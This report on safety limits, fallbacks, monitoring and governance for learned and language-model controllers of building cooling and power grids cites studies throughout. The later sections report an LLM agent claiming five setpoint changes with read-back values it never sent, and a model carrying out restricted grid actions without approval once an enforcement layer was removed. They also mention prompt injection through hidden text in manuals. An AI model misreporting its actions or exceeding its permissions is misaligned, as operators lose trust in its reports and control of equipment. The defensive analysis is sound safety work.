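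On a power grid, a protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when they indicate a fault, often within a fraction of a second. Another relay prevents a breaker from closing when the voltages on its two sides are out of step. The grid simulator described earlier imitates the protective relay by tripping a line loaded above 150%.

Interlocks, relays and breakers protect equipment, but they can interrupt service to do so. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves that line but can overload neighbouring ones. In the Belgian home trial, the main breaker tripped, which protected the wiring but cut off power to the house. An owner who relies on these devices alone can therefore expect less equipment damage but not fewer interruptions.

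### Commands left behind

A BACnet command stays in its slot until someone replaces or releases it. Releasing it means writing the special value NULL at the same priority level, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains. A program that crashes or loses its connection cannot release its commands.

Suppose the learned controller writes 60% to the fan at level 10 at 15:00 and then goes offline. At 18:00 the school closes and the schedule writes 0% at level 16. Level 10 still contains 60%, so the fan runs all night. A leftover setpoint can do more harm. If the last command was 18°C supply air, chosen on a cool morning, the classrooms will overheat in the afternoon because the colder setpoints sent by the conventional rules have no effect.

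A release can also fail without an error. In a forum question, *volttron actuator agent rpc revert not working*, a programmer describes using VOLTTRON to put heating and cooling controls into unoccupied mode at level 10. The program then called the function to release the command, and its log recorded success. But a separate scanning tool showed the value still in place, taking priority over the building's own occupancy schedule at level 12. The programmer found the fault only by reading the device. This is a single anecdote, but reading the device is a sensible step after any release.

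A timeout limits how long a command can stay in effect without being renewed. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes one for equipment that takes its occupancy mode from a central system. If an installer enables the timeout, the equipment returns to occupied mode when no write arrives for 15 minutes, or for another period the user sets. Occupied mode may waste energy in an empty building, but it avoids leaving people without heating or cooling.

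The timeout has to fit the command interval. A 15-minute limit tolerates two missed messages if commands arrive every five minutes, but it would take control away in the middle of every interval if they arrive every half hour. The learned controller must also resend values that have not changed, because the BMS would otherwise treat its silence as a failure. When the timeout expires, the BMS has to empty the learned controller's slot, because a safe value written at a lower priority would not override the old command.

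A heartbeat is a separate signal showing that the software is running. VOLTTRON's heartbeat writes 1 and 0 alternately to a chosen point, every 60 seconds by default. The value has to change because a constant 1 would look the same after a crash. If the signal stops changing, the device should drop VOLTTRON's commands and resume normal operation, but someone has to program it to do so.

VOLTTRON's heartbeat shows only that the platform is running. If the learned controller freezes while the platform keeps working, the heartbeat continues and the old commands stay in effect. A timeout on the commands catches this failure, but a heartbeat can detect a platform failure sooner, so it is best to use both.

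### Google's data-centre system

Google (2016) announced that machine learning from DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. At that stage the software recommended changes, and operators vetted each one before making it. The operators learned some useful practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether the software could make the changes itself.

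*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled cooling directly. Every five minutes, cloud software took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety constraints. It checked the choice against the data-centre operators' list of limits. The on-site control system then checked the command against its own limits before carrying it out.

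Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the model has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each command in the cloud and again on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations of the safety constraints |
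| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant when the learned controller is off |
| Human override | Takes precedence over any command from the software |

Uncertainty estimation relies on the learned model to assess itself, but the on-site check, the backup rules and the human override can work even when the model is badly wrong. The announcement does not explain what the plant does if it loses communication with the cloud, a case that would need a timeout or heartbeat.

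Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, energy savings per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Those figures compare the plant with its performance before the software took over. They are weaker evidence than BCOOLER's alternate-day tests, because weather, load or equipment could also have changed.

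The earlier 40% figure has drawn more criticism. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the result had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that it remains the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such savings are not always comparable and may not carry over to other sites.

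Researchers disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning, a term that does not appear in Gamble and Gao's announcement. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls it a reinforcement-learning algorithm, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that label needs a public primary source first. People use these labels loosely. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, which covers a different Google project, Lazic, Lu and colleagues name model-predictive control in the title but describe their work in the abstract as an application of reinforcement learning.

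The clearest later statement from Google and DeepMind is in the 2022 BCOOLER paper, where Luo and colleagues liken their "core RL algorithm" to the data-centre one. This supports describing the data-centre system as reinforcement learning. They do not report whether Google widened the operating range.

### BCOOLER's switch

At the two plants where BCOOLER ran, conventional rules controlled the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until a BMS operator turned on a switch. Trane had modified the BMS to switch safely between the two sources of commands.

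Control could return to the rules in three ways. The system switched BCOOLER off automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no command because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. The developers or the BMS provider could also switch it off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch back on before BCOOLER could resume.

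The manual step prevents control from switching repeatedly between the two controllers. Suppose a water-temperature limit is 45°F and the system switches BCOOLER off at 47°F. The rule-based controller then cools the water to 44°F. If BCOOLER could return automatically, it might warm the water to 47°F again for the same reason as before. Requiring a person to approve the return gives them a chance to find the cause first. Luo and colleagues found some sensor and data problems by investigating why the system had removed BCOOLER from control.

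The automatic exit acts only after a violation has happened. How much harm the violation does depends on the tolerance and on how quickly the plant recovers. Water that is two degrees too warm for ten minutes may affect nobody, but the same approach would be unsuitable for enforcing a limit that the plant must never exceed.

### Why the checks must be independent

An outside check is useful only if it can catch the learned controller's errors. Suppose the controller sends a harmful command once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses one harmful command in 100. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, one decision in 100,000 causes harm. At 288 decisions a day, that is about once a year.

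Now suppose that 20% of the harmful commands come from a faulty sensor that the check also uses, so that the check approves all of them. In general, the probability of harm per decision is

$$P = p\,\big[c + (1-c)\,m\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability of a harmful command, $c$ is the share of those commands whose cause also defeats the check, and $m$ is the share of the others that the check misses. With $p = 0.001$, $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.01$, harm occurs about once in 4,800 decisions, or every 17 days. Making the check perfect in all other cases would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor.

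A safety check that relies on the learned model's predictions shares the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the water will stay cold, the controller will choose a bad command and the check will let it through. BCOOLER's filter depends on such predictions, which is why its plants also needed a building management system that applied its own rules.

Sensors are the easiest dependency to miss. If the common-pipe sensor described in the last section reads low, the error can affect the automatic exit and the operator's screen as well as the learned controller. Luo and colleagues found that they could detect such errors by comparing that sensor with the one at a chiller's outlet when only that chiller is running. The two should read almost the same, but a plot showed them drifting apart, then jumping when someone recalibrated the chiller's sensors. The comparison can alert someone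 to a problem, but it cannot show which sensor is wrong.

BCOOLER filled short gaps in a sensor's data with an earlier measurement, which kept it running through brief interruptions. An outside check that also used the filled-in value could report a normal temperature while the real one was rising, so the check should use the raw reading and treat a missing one as a fault.

Both checks can also fail together if they take their limits from the same source. For example, with a unit mismatch of the kind BCOOLER's developers found, the facility configuration might set a maximum of 45, meaning 45°F, while the sensor reports in Celsius. Water at 20°C (68°F) would then pass the test. If the BMS loads its limits from the same file, the second check repeats the mistake. The BMS limits should therefore be entered separately, preferably from the equipment's documentation. Google's on-site system had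 its own set of constraints, but Gamble and Gao do not describe how independently the two sets were written.

### Handing control back

The fallback controller has to work when the learned one fails. BCOOLER's trial tested its fallback, the conventional rules, by having them run the plant every other day. Once a learned controller runs full-time, the rules may sit unused for months while staff replace pumps, recalibrate sensors and change the software. During BCOOLER's trial, engineers several times changed the program that turned its recommendations into equipment commands. Any such change could leave the plant unable to switch back to the rules without anyone noticing.

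Planned handovers can reveal these problems. Some should take place in hot weather, because rules that work on a mild day may fail when every chiller is needed. A test should also include pulling the network connection, because a real failure, unlike an orderly shutdown, may not give the software time to release its commands.

Even a working fallback can cause trouble if it takes over abruptly. Suppose the learned controller has been driving a cooling valve directly and leaves it 60% open, with the air 1°C above its target. A proportional-integral loop takes over with a gain of 20 percentage points per degree. If its integral term starts at zero, the loop immediately moves the valve to 20%, and the air gets warmer before the integral term can build up. The remedy is to choose the starting value $I_0$ so that the first output equals the last command:

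$$I_0 = u_{\text{last}} - K_p\,e = 60 - 20 \times 1 = 40$$

The valve then starts at 60% and moves gradually. If the learned controller writes setpoints instead, the BMS can move the setpoint to the fallback's value in small steps. Emergency commands should skip this smoothing, because a fan that is spreading smoke has to stop at once.

A handover also needs to preserve the record of when each machine last switched on or off. Under BCOOLER's two-hour limit on chiller switching, for example, a chiller that the learned controller stopped ten minutes before a handover should stay off. If the fallback keeps its own timer, it may restart the chiller immediately. Keeping the timer in the BMS avoids this, because the limit then applies whichever controller is in charge.

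## Harm that permitted actions can still cause

The checks described so far compare commands and measurements with specified limits. A controller can pass every check and still wear out a chiller, overheat a room or leave a classroom without enough fresh air.

### Harmful sequences of permitted commands

Starting and stopping a chiller are both permitted commands. A controller that alternated between them every five minutes would start the machine 144 times a day. Each start strains the motor and compressor, but every command would pass a check that considers commands one at a time. BCOOLER's limit of one on-off cycle every two hours would cap starts at 12 a day.

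A limit on change per step has a similar gap, because small permitted steps can add up to a large change, as in the first section's air-handler example. A cumulative limit closes this gap by capping the total change over a longer period. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a plant with such a limit, where an agent built on a language model adjusted the air-conditioning setpoints for a test chamber. One run ended after five refusals in a row, because the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its allowance.

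Limits on cycling can also leave the controller unable to meet the load. Suppose a plant has two chillers of 500 kW each, and a chiller that stops must stay off for two hours. The building needs 450 kW, so the controller stops the second chiller, which saves energy and breaks no rule. An hour later the load rises to 700 kW. The building is now 200 kW short of cooling, and the controller may not restart the second chiller for another hour.

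To avoid such traps, a designer has to work out which states leave the controller a way to stay safe. Take the classroom from the first section, which warms by 1°C for each kilowatt-hour of heat and must stay at or below 26°C. Thirty people walk in and bring 3 kW of heat. The cooling is off, and the controller may raise it by at most 1 kW per 15-minute step. This is the fastest permitted response:

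| Step | Cooling | Heat left over | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kW | 2 kW | 0.5°C |
| 2 | 2 kW | 1 kW | 0.25°C |
| 3 | 3 kW | 0 kW | 0°C |

The room warms by 0.75°C before the cooling can stop the rise. If it starts at 25.5°C, it will reach the 26°C limit after one step and 26.25°C after two, whatever the controller does. With the cooling off, the room is therefore safe only up to 25.25°C.

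Control engineers call the states from which a controller can maintain safety a control invariant set. It is the largest set $V$ of states within the limits that satisfies

$$\text{for every } s \in V \text{ there is an } a \in F(s) \text{ such that } f(s,a,d) \in V \text{ for all } d \in D$$

Here $F(s)$ contains the feasible commands in state $s$, $f$ gives the next state, and $D$ contains the disturbances the designer allows for, such as thirty people arriving. To find $V$, software starts with every state within the limits and deletes those that no command can keep inside the set. More states may fail the test once the set is smaller, so the software repeats the process until a pass deletes nothing. In the example, the first pass deletes a room at 26°C with 1 kW of cooling. The second pass deletes a room at 25.5°C with no cooling, because its best command leads to the state deleted in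 the first pass.

The state has to include any history that restricts the next command, such as the present cooling output or the time since each chiller stopped. This makes the calculation hard for a whole plant. Luo and colleagues gave BCOOLER 50 measurements, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be $10^{50}$ states to test. Their hand-written rules for the number of chillers approximated part of this calculation.

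### A limit measured by a faulty sensor

BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint, mentioned earlier, shows that a controller can stay within every written limit without anyone knowing whether the plant is within them too. The limit was 45°F at the sensor in the common pipe, and the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than that one.

BCOOLER's networks retrained every day on the latest data, so they learned this gap without anyone programming a correction for it. The controller's goal was to make the supply water as warm as the limit allowed, and the networks predicted that a 47°F setpoint would achieve this.

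Let $T$ be the true water temperature, and let $b_{\text{common}}$ and $b_{\text{chiller}}$ be the errors of the two sensors. If the water is equally warm at both, the readings differ by

$$(T + b_{\text{chiller}}) - (T + b_{\text{common}}) = b_{\text{chiller}} - b_{\text{common}} = 2$$

The data reveal only the difference between the errors, which is consistent with very different water temperatures:

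| Sensor errors | True temperature at a 47°F setpoint | True temperature at a 45°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 45°F | 43°F |
| Chiller sensor reads 1°F high, common sensor 1°F low | 46°F | 44°F |
| Common sensor reads 2°F low | 47°F | 45°F |

If only the chiller's sensor was wrong, BCOOLER's learned correction stopped the plant from overcooling its water. But if the error was in the common sensor alone, an ordinary 45°F setpoint would have met the true limit, and the correction let the water get warmer than that limit. Warmer water also removes less moisture from the air, so the building could become humid before anyone complained about the heat.

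The reward makes it more dangerous for the common sensor to read low than to read high. When the sensor reads low, a controller that runs right up to the limit exceeds it by the full error. A high reading makes the plant produce colder water than it needs, which wastes energy.

A reference thermometer can show which sensor is wrong. Until someone uses one, the operator can cap the chiller's setpoint, for example at 46°F. The cap keeps the water at 46°F instead of 47°F if the common sensor is wrong, but the plant loses one degree of legitimate saving if the chiller's sensor is the faulty one. Automatic checks can catch more obvious faults that Luo and colleagues found, such as stuck sensors and physically implausible readings. Slow drift is harder to spot because the equipment also changes slowly as mineral deposits and dirt build up on the heat exchangers.

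Falsified readings, like faulty ones, can lead a controller to choose permitted but harmful commands. Independent measurements help against both, as long as no single fault or intruder can affect them all.

### Goals missing from the reward

BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step, so everything else the building needed had to be in the constraints. If a need is in neither the reward nor the constraints, the controller gets no reward for meeting it and may save energy by leaving it unmet.

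Ventilation is the obvious example. On a hot day, outdoor air has to be cooled, so a controller rewarded only for saving energy will tend to close the outdoor-air damper as far as it may. The carbon dioxide (CO₂) in a room eventually settles at

$$C_{\text{in}} = C_{\text{out}} + 10^6\,\frac{G}{q}$$

in parts per million (ppm), where $G$ is the CO₂ each person breathes out and $q$ is the outdoor air supplied per person, both in litres per second. With a typical $G$ of 0.005 and 420 ppm outdoors, 8 litres per second gives 1,045 ppm. Cutting the supply to 2 litres per second gives 2,920 ppm. For thirty people, with the outdoor air 10°C warmer than the room, the cut saves about 2.2 kW of cooling. The thermostat readings look perfect, while the air becomes stale.

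BCOOLER could not have saved energy this way, because all twelve of its controls were on the water side of the cooling system. But it could have affected humidity by warming the chilled water. Restricting a controller's actions therefore protects a goal left out of its objective only if none of the permitted actions can affect that goal.

Measured cases of learned controllers cutting ventilation are hard to find, and one reason may be that researchers often have not measured CO₂, so they could not have reported a rise. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications*, from 2022, lists neglect of indoor air quality among the gaps in the field. Its classification includes air-quality controllers with on/off and other discrete actions, but none with purely continuous ones.

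The closest measured examples, described earlier, involve other goals, such as comfort in the Indiana house and chiller energy in the Chinese server rooms. Humidity control can get worse even when designers set a humidity limit, as it did under the DQN controller in the simulated office.

A controller can still save energy when it also pursues the missing goal. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) cites a simulation in which ChatGPT coordinated heating and cooling for both comfort and CO₂ and reduced energy use by 16.8%.

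The simplest protection is a minimum damper opening, like the 10% minimum in the Smart Buildings Challenge. Software can guarantee this minimum, but the right value depends on how many people are in the room. With a fixed supply of 60 litres per second, CO₂ settles at about 1,250 ppm with ten people in the room and 2,920 ppm with thirty. A limit on measured CO₂ adapts to the number of people, but it relies on a prediction and a sensor, either of which may be wrong. Using both a minimum opening and a CO₂ limit therefore makes sense.

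### Agents without a fixed list of levers

BCOOLER's designers could list its whole action space in a table. This is not always possible for an agent built on a large language model (LLM), which is software trained to produce text. A program around the model turns some of that text into actions. If the program accepts only a setpoint's name and a number, the action space is as narrow as BCOOLER's. If it runs any code the model writes, or lets the model call a building's software interface freely, the action space includes everything the agent's account can reach.

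*ThermoLLM* (2026) lets an LLM control only ten bounded numbers, the heating and cooling setpoints of five simulated zones. Every 15 minutes, the LLM plans these setpoints for the next 75 minutes, and the software applies only the first interval. If the plan is missing a value or breaks a constraint, the software rejects it and uses a rule-based fallback within the same bounds.

Other studies give the model more responsibility. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) evaluates a model that commits household appliance schedules itself, so the test has to cover whether its actions are valid. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), GPT-5 coordinated seven continuous actuators over a five-day evaluation, using only a written description of the equipment and the building's measurements. How well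 such controllers stayed within constraints still depended on the model, the prompt and the objective. The paper suggests placing an independent safety supervisor between the model and the equipment, and warns against treating the model's explanation as a safety check, because fluent text can be false.

A designer can state an agent's scope in its instructions or enforce it through permissions. Suppose an agent is instructed to change only the classroom air handler's supply-air setpoint and to keep it between 12 and 18°C. If the agent's account can write to every point in the BMS, only the model's compliance keeps the agent from switching off the fan. Restricting the account to that setpoint and adding a range check in the BMS enforces the same scope even if the model misreads its instructions.

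Permissions also have to account for indirect control. An agent that is allowed to edit the occupancy schedule can stop the ventilation by marking a school day as a holiday, without sending a command to the fan.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none ready for industry use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. The only evidence from live control came from one programme in a real office, which reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks under human oversight. The review concludes that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment capacity. It also warns of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a manual or work order redirect the agent. The account's permissions also limit the damage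 from such an attack, because the hidden text cannot expand them.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested enforcement on a simulated version of the Greek transmission grid. An LLM chose among nine approved tools for retrieving data and running grid studies. A separate layer of ordinary code checked each request, limited the number of steps, and blocked three of the tools until an operator approved the call. They ran 118 tasks three times with each of four models, and the layer enforced the rules in all 1,416 runs, including those with deliberate attempts to bypass them. When they removed the layer, one of the same models carried out the restricted action without approval in all 45 runs where approval was required.

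This is good evidence that code outside the model can keep an agent within its permissions. It is weaker evidence about the harm that permitted actions can cause. In the main test of 590 runs, the model requested a study of one line instead of two three times. The layer correctly held these requests for approval, but it could not detect the error. The test program approved the proposals in place of a human operator, so the study does not show whether a busy person would notice the mistake. The restricted tools ran forecasts and simulations, and none switched real equipment.

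The agent in *Narrow and Deep* controlled real equipment through a safety layer. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received in 14 runs, including 15 for setpoints that were off limits in the run concerned. In another run, the agent sent no command for more than three hours while its messages reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. Permissions cannot prevent this failure because the agent is always allowed to send no command. An operator can detect it by checking the plant's own records.

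*Grid-Agent* (2025) tries each action in a simulated copy of the network, checks for new violations and reverses any plan that fails to improve the grid. Reversing a plan works well in a simulation, but on a live grid, closing a breaker again does not undo a blackout caused by opening it. Dividing the work among several agents adds another risk. *OptAgent* (2026), which uses specialist agents to run building simulations, identifies poor coordination between them and the agent in charge as a major source of failure.

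### Limits that block the response to a fault

Tighter limits reduce many of these risks, but they can also stop a controller from responding when something breaks. Letting the classroom's cooling rise by only 0.5 kW per step instead of 1 kW would protect the compressor from sudden changes, but the room would warm by almost 1.9°C before the cooling caught up. The room would therefore have to be at about 24.1°C or below before the thirty people arrived, a safety margin more than twice as large as with the 1 kW limit.

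The two-hour chiller rule can fail in the same way. If one chiller breaks down ten minutes after the other has stopped, the rule keeps the working one off for nearly two hours. Protecting the chiller from an extra start may be worth some discomfort in an office, but in a clinic the loss of cooling is probably worse than the extra start.

The live runs in *Narrow and Deep* offer some evidence of overly tight limits. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint, so the layer blocked a change that the agent had good reason to request. But the study does not show that this caused a failure. Two runs missed their target range, and both started with the chamber unusually warm after other people's experiments. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after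 41 minutes. BCOOLER's conflicting constraints and the shortened action lists for the grid raise the same concern, but they don't show how often tight limits make a fault worse either.

Limits can be looser in the direction that is usually safe. If the classroom's cooling could rise by 3 kW at once but fall by only 1 kW per step, the room could start at 26°C and stay within its temperature limit. For other controls, the safe direction depends on the fault. Running a fan faster helps cool an overheated room but spreads smoke in a fire. The designer can then keep the learned controller's limits tight and give the wider range to the fallback controller or a human operator, if they can take over before the room gets too hot.

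## Who sets the limits, and what rules and guidance require

Widening a limit can move risk from one group to another. If a school lets its learned controller warm the supply air to 18°C instead of 16°C, the chiller may use less electricity, which benefits the owner. But the pupils may have to sit in a warmer room, and the caretaker will hear the complaints. A better algorithm can't settle how much discomfort a given saving is worth. Whoever sets what the controller may adjust, and within what ranges, therefore also decides how much say each of these people has over the building.

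### Who holds which limit

Even a single home battery can have limits from several parties:

| Limit | Who usually sets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage and temperature of the cells | Battery manufacturer | Prevent damage and fire |
| Import and export at the meter | Network operator | Keep shared cables and transformers within their ratings |
| Reserve for power cuts | Energy supplier or household | Keep the home running in an outage |
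| Power within the remaining range | Learned controller | Reduce the bill or earn revenue |

The battery reserve is the limit most open to dispute. Base Power's 20% minimum in Texas may suit most homes, but a household that depends on a medical device might want 60%. If the supplier can change the reserve remotely, the household can rely on its preferred level only as far as the contract guarantees it.

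In a commercial building, the owner pays for the energy and equipment, the operator knows the plant's faults, and the vendor knows the software. The occupants are affected by the result but often can't change any setting. A vendor who earns a share of the savings gains from a wider range of allowed settings but doesn't experience the discomfort it may cause, so the vendor should propose ranges and the owner and operator should approve them. Occupants can have some direct authority, such as a wall thermostat that shifts the room's target temperature by 1°C regardless of what the learned controller sets.

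A list of levers is much easier to inspect than a neural network. BCOOLER's twelve levers fit in a table, and an engineer could check its 83 constraints against the equipment manuals one at a time, but nobody can check the weights of its ten networks that way. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes one method for explaining a network's decisions, SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. But CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, leaves open whether such methods are adequate for industrial equipment.

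The list shows which commands the software can send, but not how the building will respond. It has to match the permissions in the BMS. A tester can check this by using the controller's account to try to write to points that aren't on the list. Every attempt should fail.

### Before the controller goes live

CISA advises owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. If learned control still looks worthwhile, the owner should next list every point that the controller's account could write to, including points nobody plans to use. The list should give each point's units, the programs that write to it now, and the equipment that depends on it. It should also note whether the point has a priority array, because an operator's manual command may not last without one.

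Someone who knows the plant then analyses the hazards of each lever. What happens if the lever stays at its lowest permitted value all day, or at its highest? What if it moves back and forth as fast as the limits allow, or stays at its last value after the software crashes? What if a sensor that the controller relies on reads two degrees low? For the classroom air handler, the results might look like this:

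| Writable point | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-air setpoint | Classrooms overheat during a long spell at 18°C | Expose at 12–18°C, with a 26°C limit on the warmest room |
| Outdoor-air damper | Stale air when nearly closed, a frozen coil when wide open in winter | Expose, with a minimum opening and a lower maximum in cold weather |
| Supply fan on/off | No ventilation, or motor wear from frequent starts | Leave to the building's schedule |
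| Occupancy schedule | Marking a school day as a holiday stops the ventilation | Withhold |
| Low-temperature alarm limit | Staff get no warning before a coil freezes | Withhold |

The occupancy schedule and the alarm limit belong in the inventory even if the vendor never proposes to use them.

Levers also interact, so the analysis has to consider combinations. The number of pairs among $k$ levers is

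$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

BCOOLER's twelve levers form 66 pairs. The simulated building with 50 zones described earlier has 111 levers, which form 6,105 pairs. Many of those pairs are alike, such as the dampers of two similar rooms, so an engineer could review them by type. But each new lever adds more pairs than the one before, which is a good reason to leave out levers expected to save little.

A named person should then approve each range in writing. CISA recommends clear roles for everyone involved, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The approver must know enough to question the hazard analysis and have the authority to refuse approval, so the building's head of facilities is a better choice than the vendor's project manager. If one person is named, the night operator also knows whom to call about changing a limit.

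Testing should start away from the live plant. CISA recommends dedicated test equipment first, then more realistic systems that include real hardware. An advisory trial can follow, in which the software reads the live sensors and recommends commands while the existing rules keep running the plant. Ali and colleagues' valve controller has reached this stage in 104 hotel units.

How much can an advisory trial prove? Suppose operators review $n$ recommendations and find none harmful. The highest rate of harmful recommendations, $p$, that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

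$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A controller that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 4,032 in two weeks. Even if none of them is harmful, the true rate of harmful commands could still be as high as one in 1,344, or about one every five days. The calculation assumes that each recommendation is an independent test, but in practice consecutive ones are nearly the same. Two weeks in May also won't show how the controller behaves in a July heatwave.

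The trial also can't show where a long sequence of the controller's own commands would lead, because nobody carries out the recommendations and the plant stays in the states that the conventional rules produce. The first live period should therefore limit the controller to narrow ranges and little equipment, with staff present. Zhan and colleagues expanded their controller's authority in stages like this, as did Google.

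The last step before launch is to create a versioned record of the controller's limits, so that someone can find out a year later what it was allowed to do at a given time and why. A file like BCOOLER's facility configuration covers the technical part. For each limit, the owner adds the reason, the approver's name, the date, the software version and the equipment covered. Every change creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. If the log shows a 17.5°C command on a day when the approved maximum was 17°C, either the enforcement failed or someone changed the limit without approval.

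### What should trigger a fresh review

New equipment is the obvious reason to review the limits, since a replacement chiller may need more water flow than the old one, making a previously safe range unsafe. A new or relocated sensor is another reason, because any limit on a measurement depends on the sensor that takes it. The limits also need review when people use the building differently, since a room that was warm but tolerable as an office may be unsuitable as a clinic.

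Software updates, including changes to the program that turns recommendations into equipment commands, can change what a command does even when the list of things the AI may control stays the same. CISA advises owners to get details from vendors about the AI in their products. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a disclosure should prompt an immediate review.

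Any wider range also needs new approval, however small the change. Five increases of 0.5°C would raise the supply-air maximum from 18 to 20.5°C, which the approver might have refused as a single request. Each request should show the original range beside the new one, to guard against the gradual loosening that BCOOLER's constraint reviews tended to produce.

Retraining is harder to handle because it can happen often. BCOOLER's networks retrained every day, and nobody can repeat a hazard analysis daily. The original review has to rely on limits that hold whatever the networks learn, with monitoring to catch a decline in performance. A change to the reward, the algorithm or the set of sensors should prompt a new review because it alters what the networks are learning to do. The owner can also set review triggers based on operating experience, such as three automatic returns to the conventional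 rules in a month.

### Guidance for operational technology

Nine agencies issued the CISA guidance in December 2025. CISA and Australia's Cyber Security Centre wrote it in collaboration with other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Its definition of OT, from the US standards institute NIST, lists building management systems and fire control systems as examples. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice would also make sense in an ordinary office building.

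CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and possible delays. It also wants every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with defined thresholds for when to do so. This advice supports the fallback arrangements described earlier, including BCOOLER's automatic exit.

Owners should also log the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of ordinary machines and users. If the learned controller shares an account with the building's schedule, an investigator may not be able to tell which program set the supply air to 18°C before the classrooms overheated. Giving the controller its own account and BACnet priority level would help, as long as the BMS keeps a history of writes.

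CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside software persistent access to the plant's network. This suits software that only analyses data, but it is awkward for a cloud-based controller, which has to send commands back into the plant every five minutes. One compromise is a small on-site program that fetches each command, checks it against locally stored limits and writes it to the equipment. The cloud software then has no direct connection to the equipment, but a bad command within the limits can still get through.

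The guidance is stricter about language models, which CISA says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. It gives less help with deciding what a learned controller may control. Both of its worked examples cover predictive maintenance, where the software forecasts faults or recommends repairs but does not run equipment. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards have mostly been written with office IT in mind. The guidance is voluntary and does not change any existing legal duty.

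Grid bodies are also cautious. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, published a white paper on AI in November 2024. The white paper recommends that human operators have the final input on actions that AI generates. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, it has no legal force.

The ERCOT paper, from August 2025, takes a similar position on real-time operations. It describes machine learning as a source of information and recommendations that would help operators decide faster. It lists two current uses: forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads, and detecting anomalies in market prices. Neither involves switching equipment. ERCOT sees potential for AI-driven automation to improve real-time control, so its present caution may not last.

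### When the EU treats a controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, but the classification does not ban them. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

The Commission explained how it reads the rules in May 2026, in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A controller falls into the critical-infrastructure category only if it meets three conditions, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) calls a narrow gateway:

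- Its provider intends it to be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm to people or damage to property.
- It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organization using it is one that an EU country has designated as a critical entity.

Heating supply here means district heating and cooling, in which a central plant serves many buildings. The broader electricity category includes generation, transmission, distribution, storage, demand response, and aggregation, which combines many small devices into one service. Data-centre services count as digital infrastructure.

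The European Commission explicitly excludes systems that only optimize performance, such as efficiency or cost. Applied to controllers like those described earlier, the draft seems to give these results:

| Controller | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air-handler controller in a school | Outside | The school's own ventilation is not one of the listed supplies |
| Energy optimizer at a designated district-cooling company, with separate protection | Outside | It saves energy and protects nothing |
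| The same optimizer, if the pipes also rely on it to prevent excess pressure | High-risk | It directly protects the pipes |
| Battery controller that earns revenue for a designated aggregator | Outside | The batteries have their own protection |
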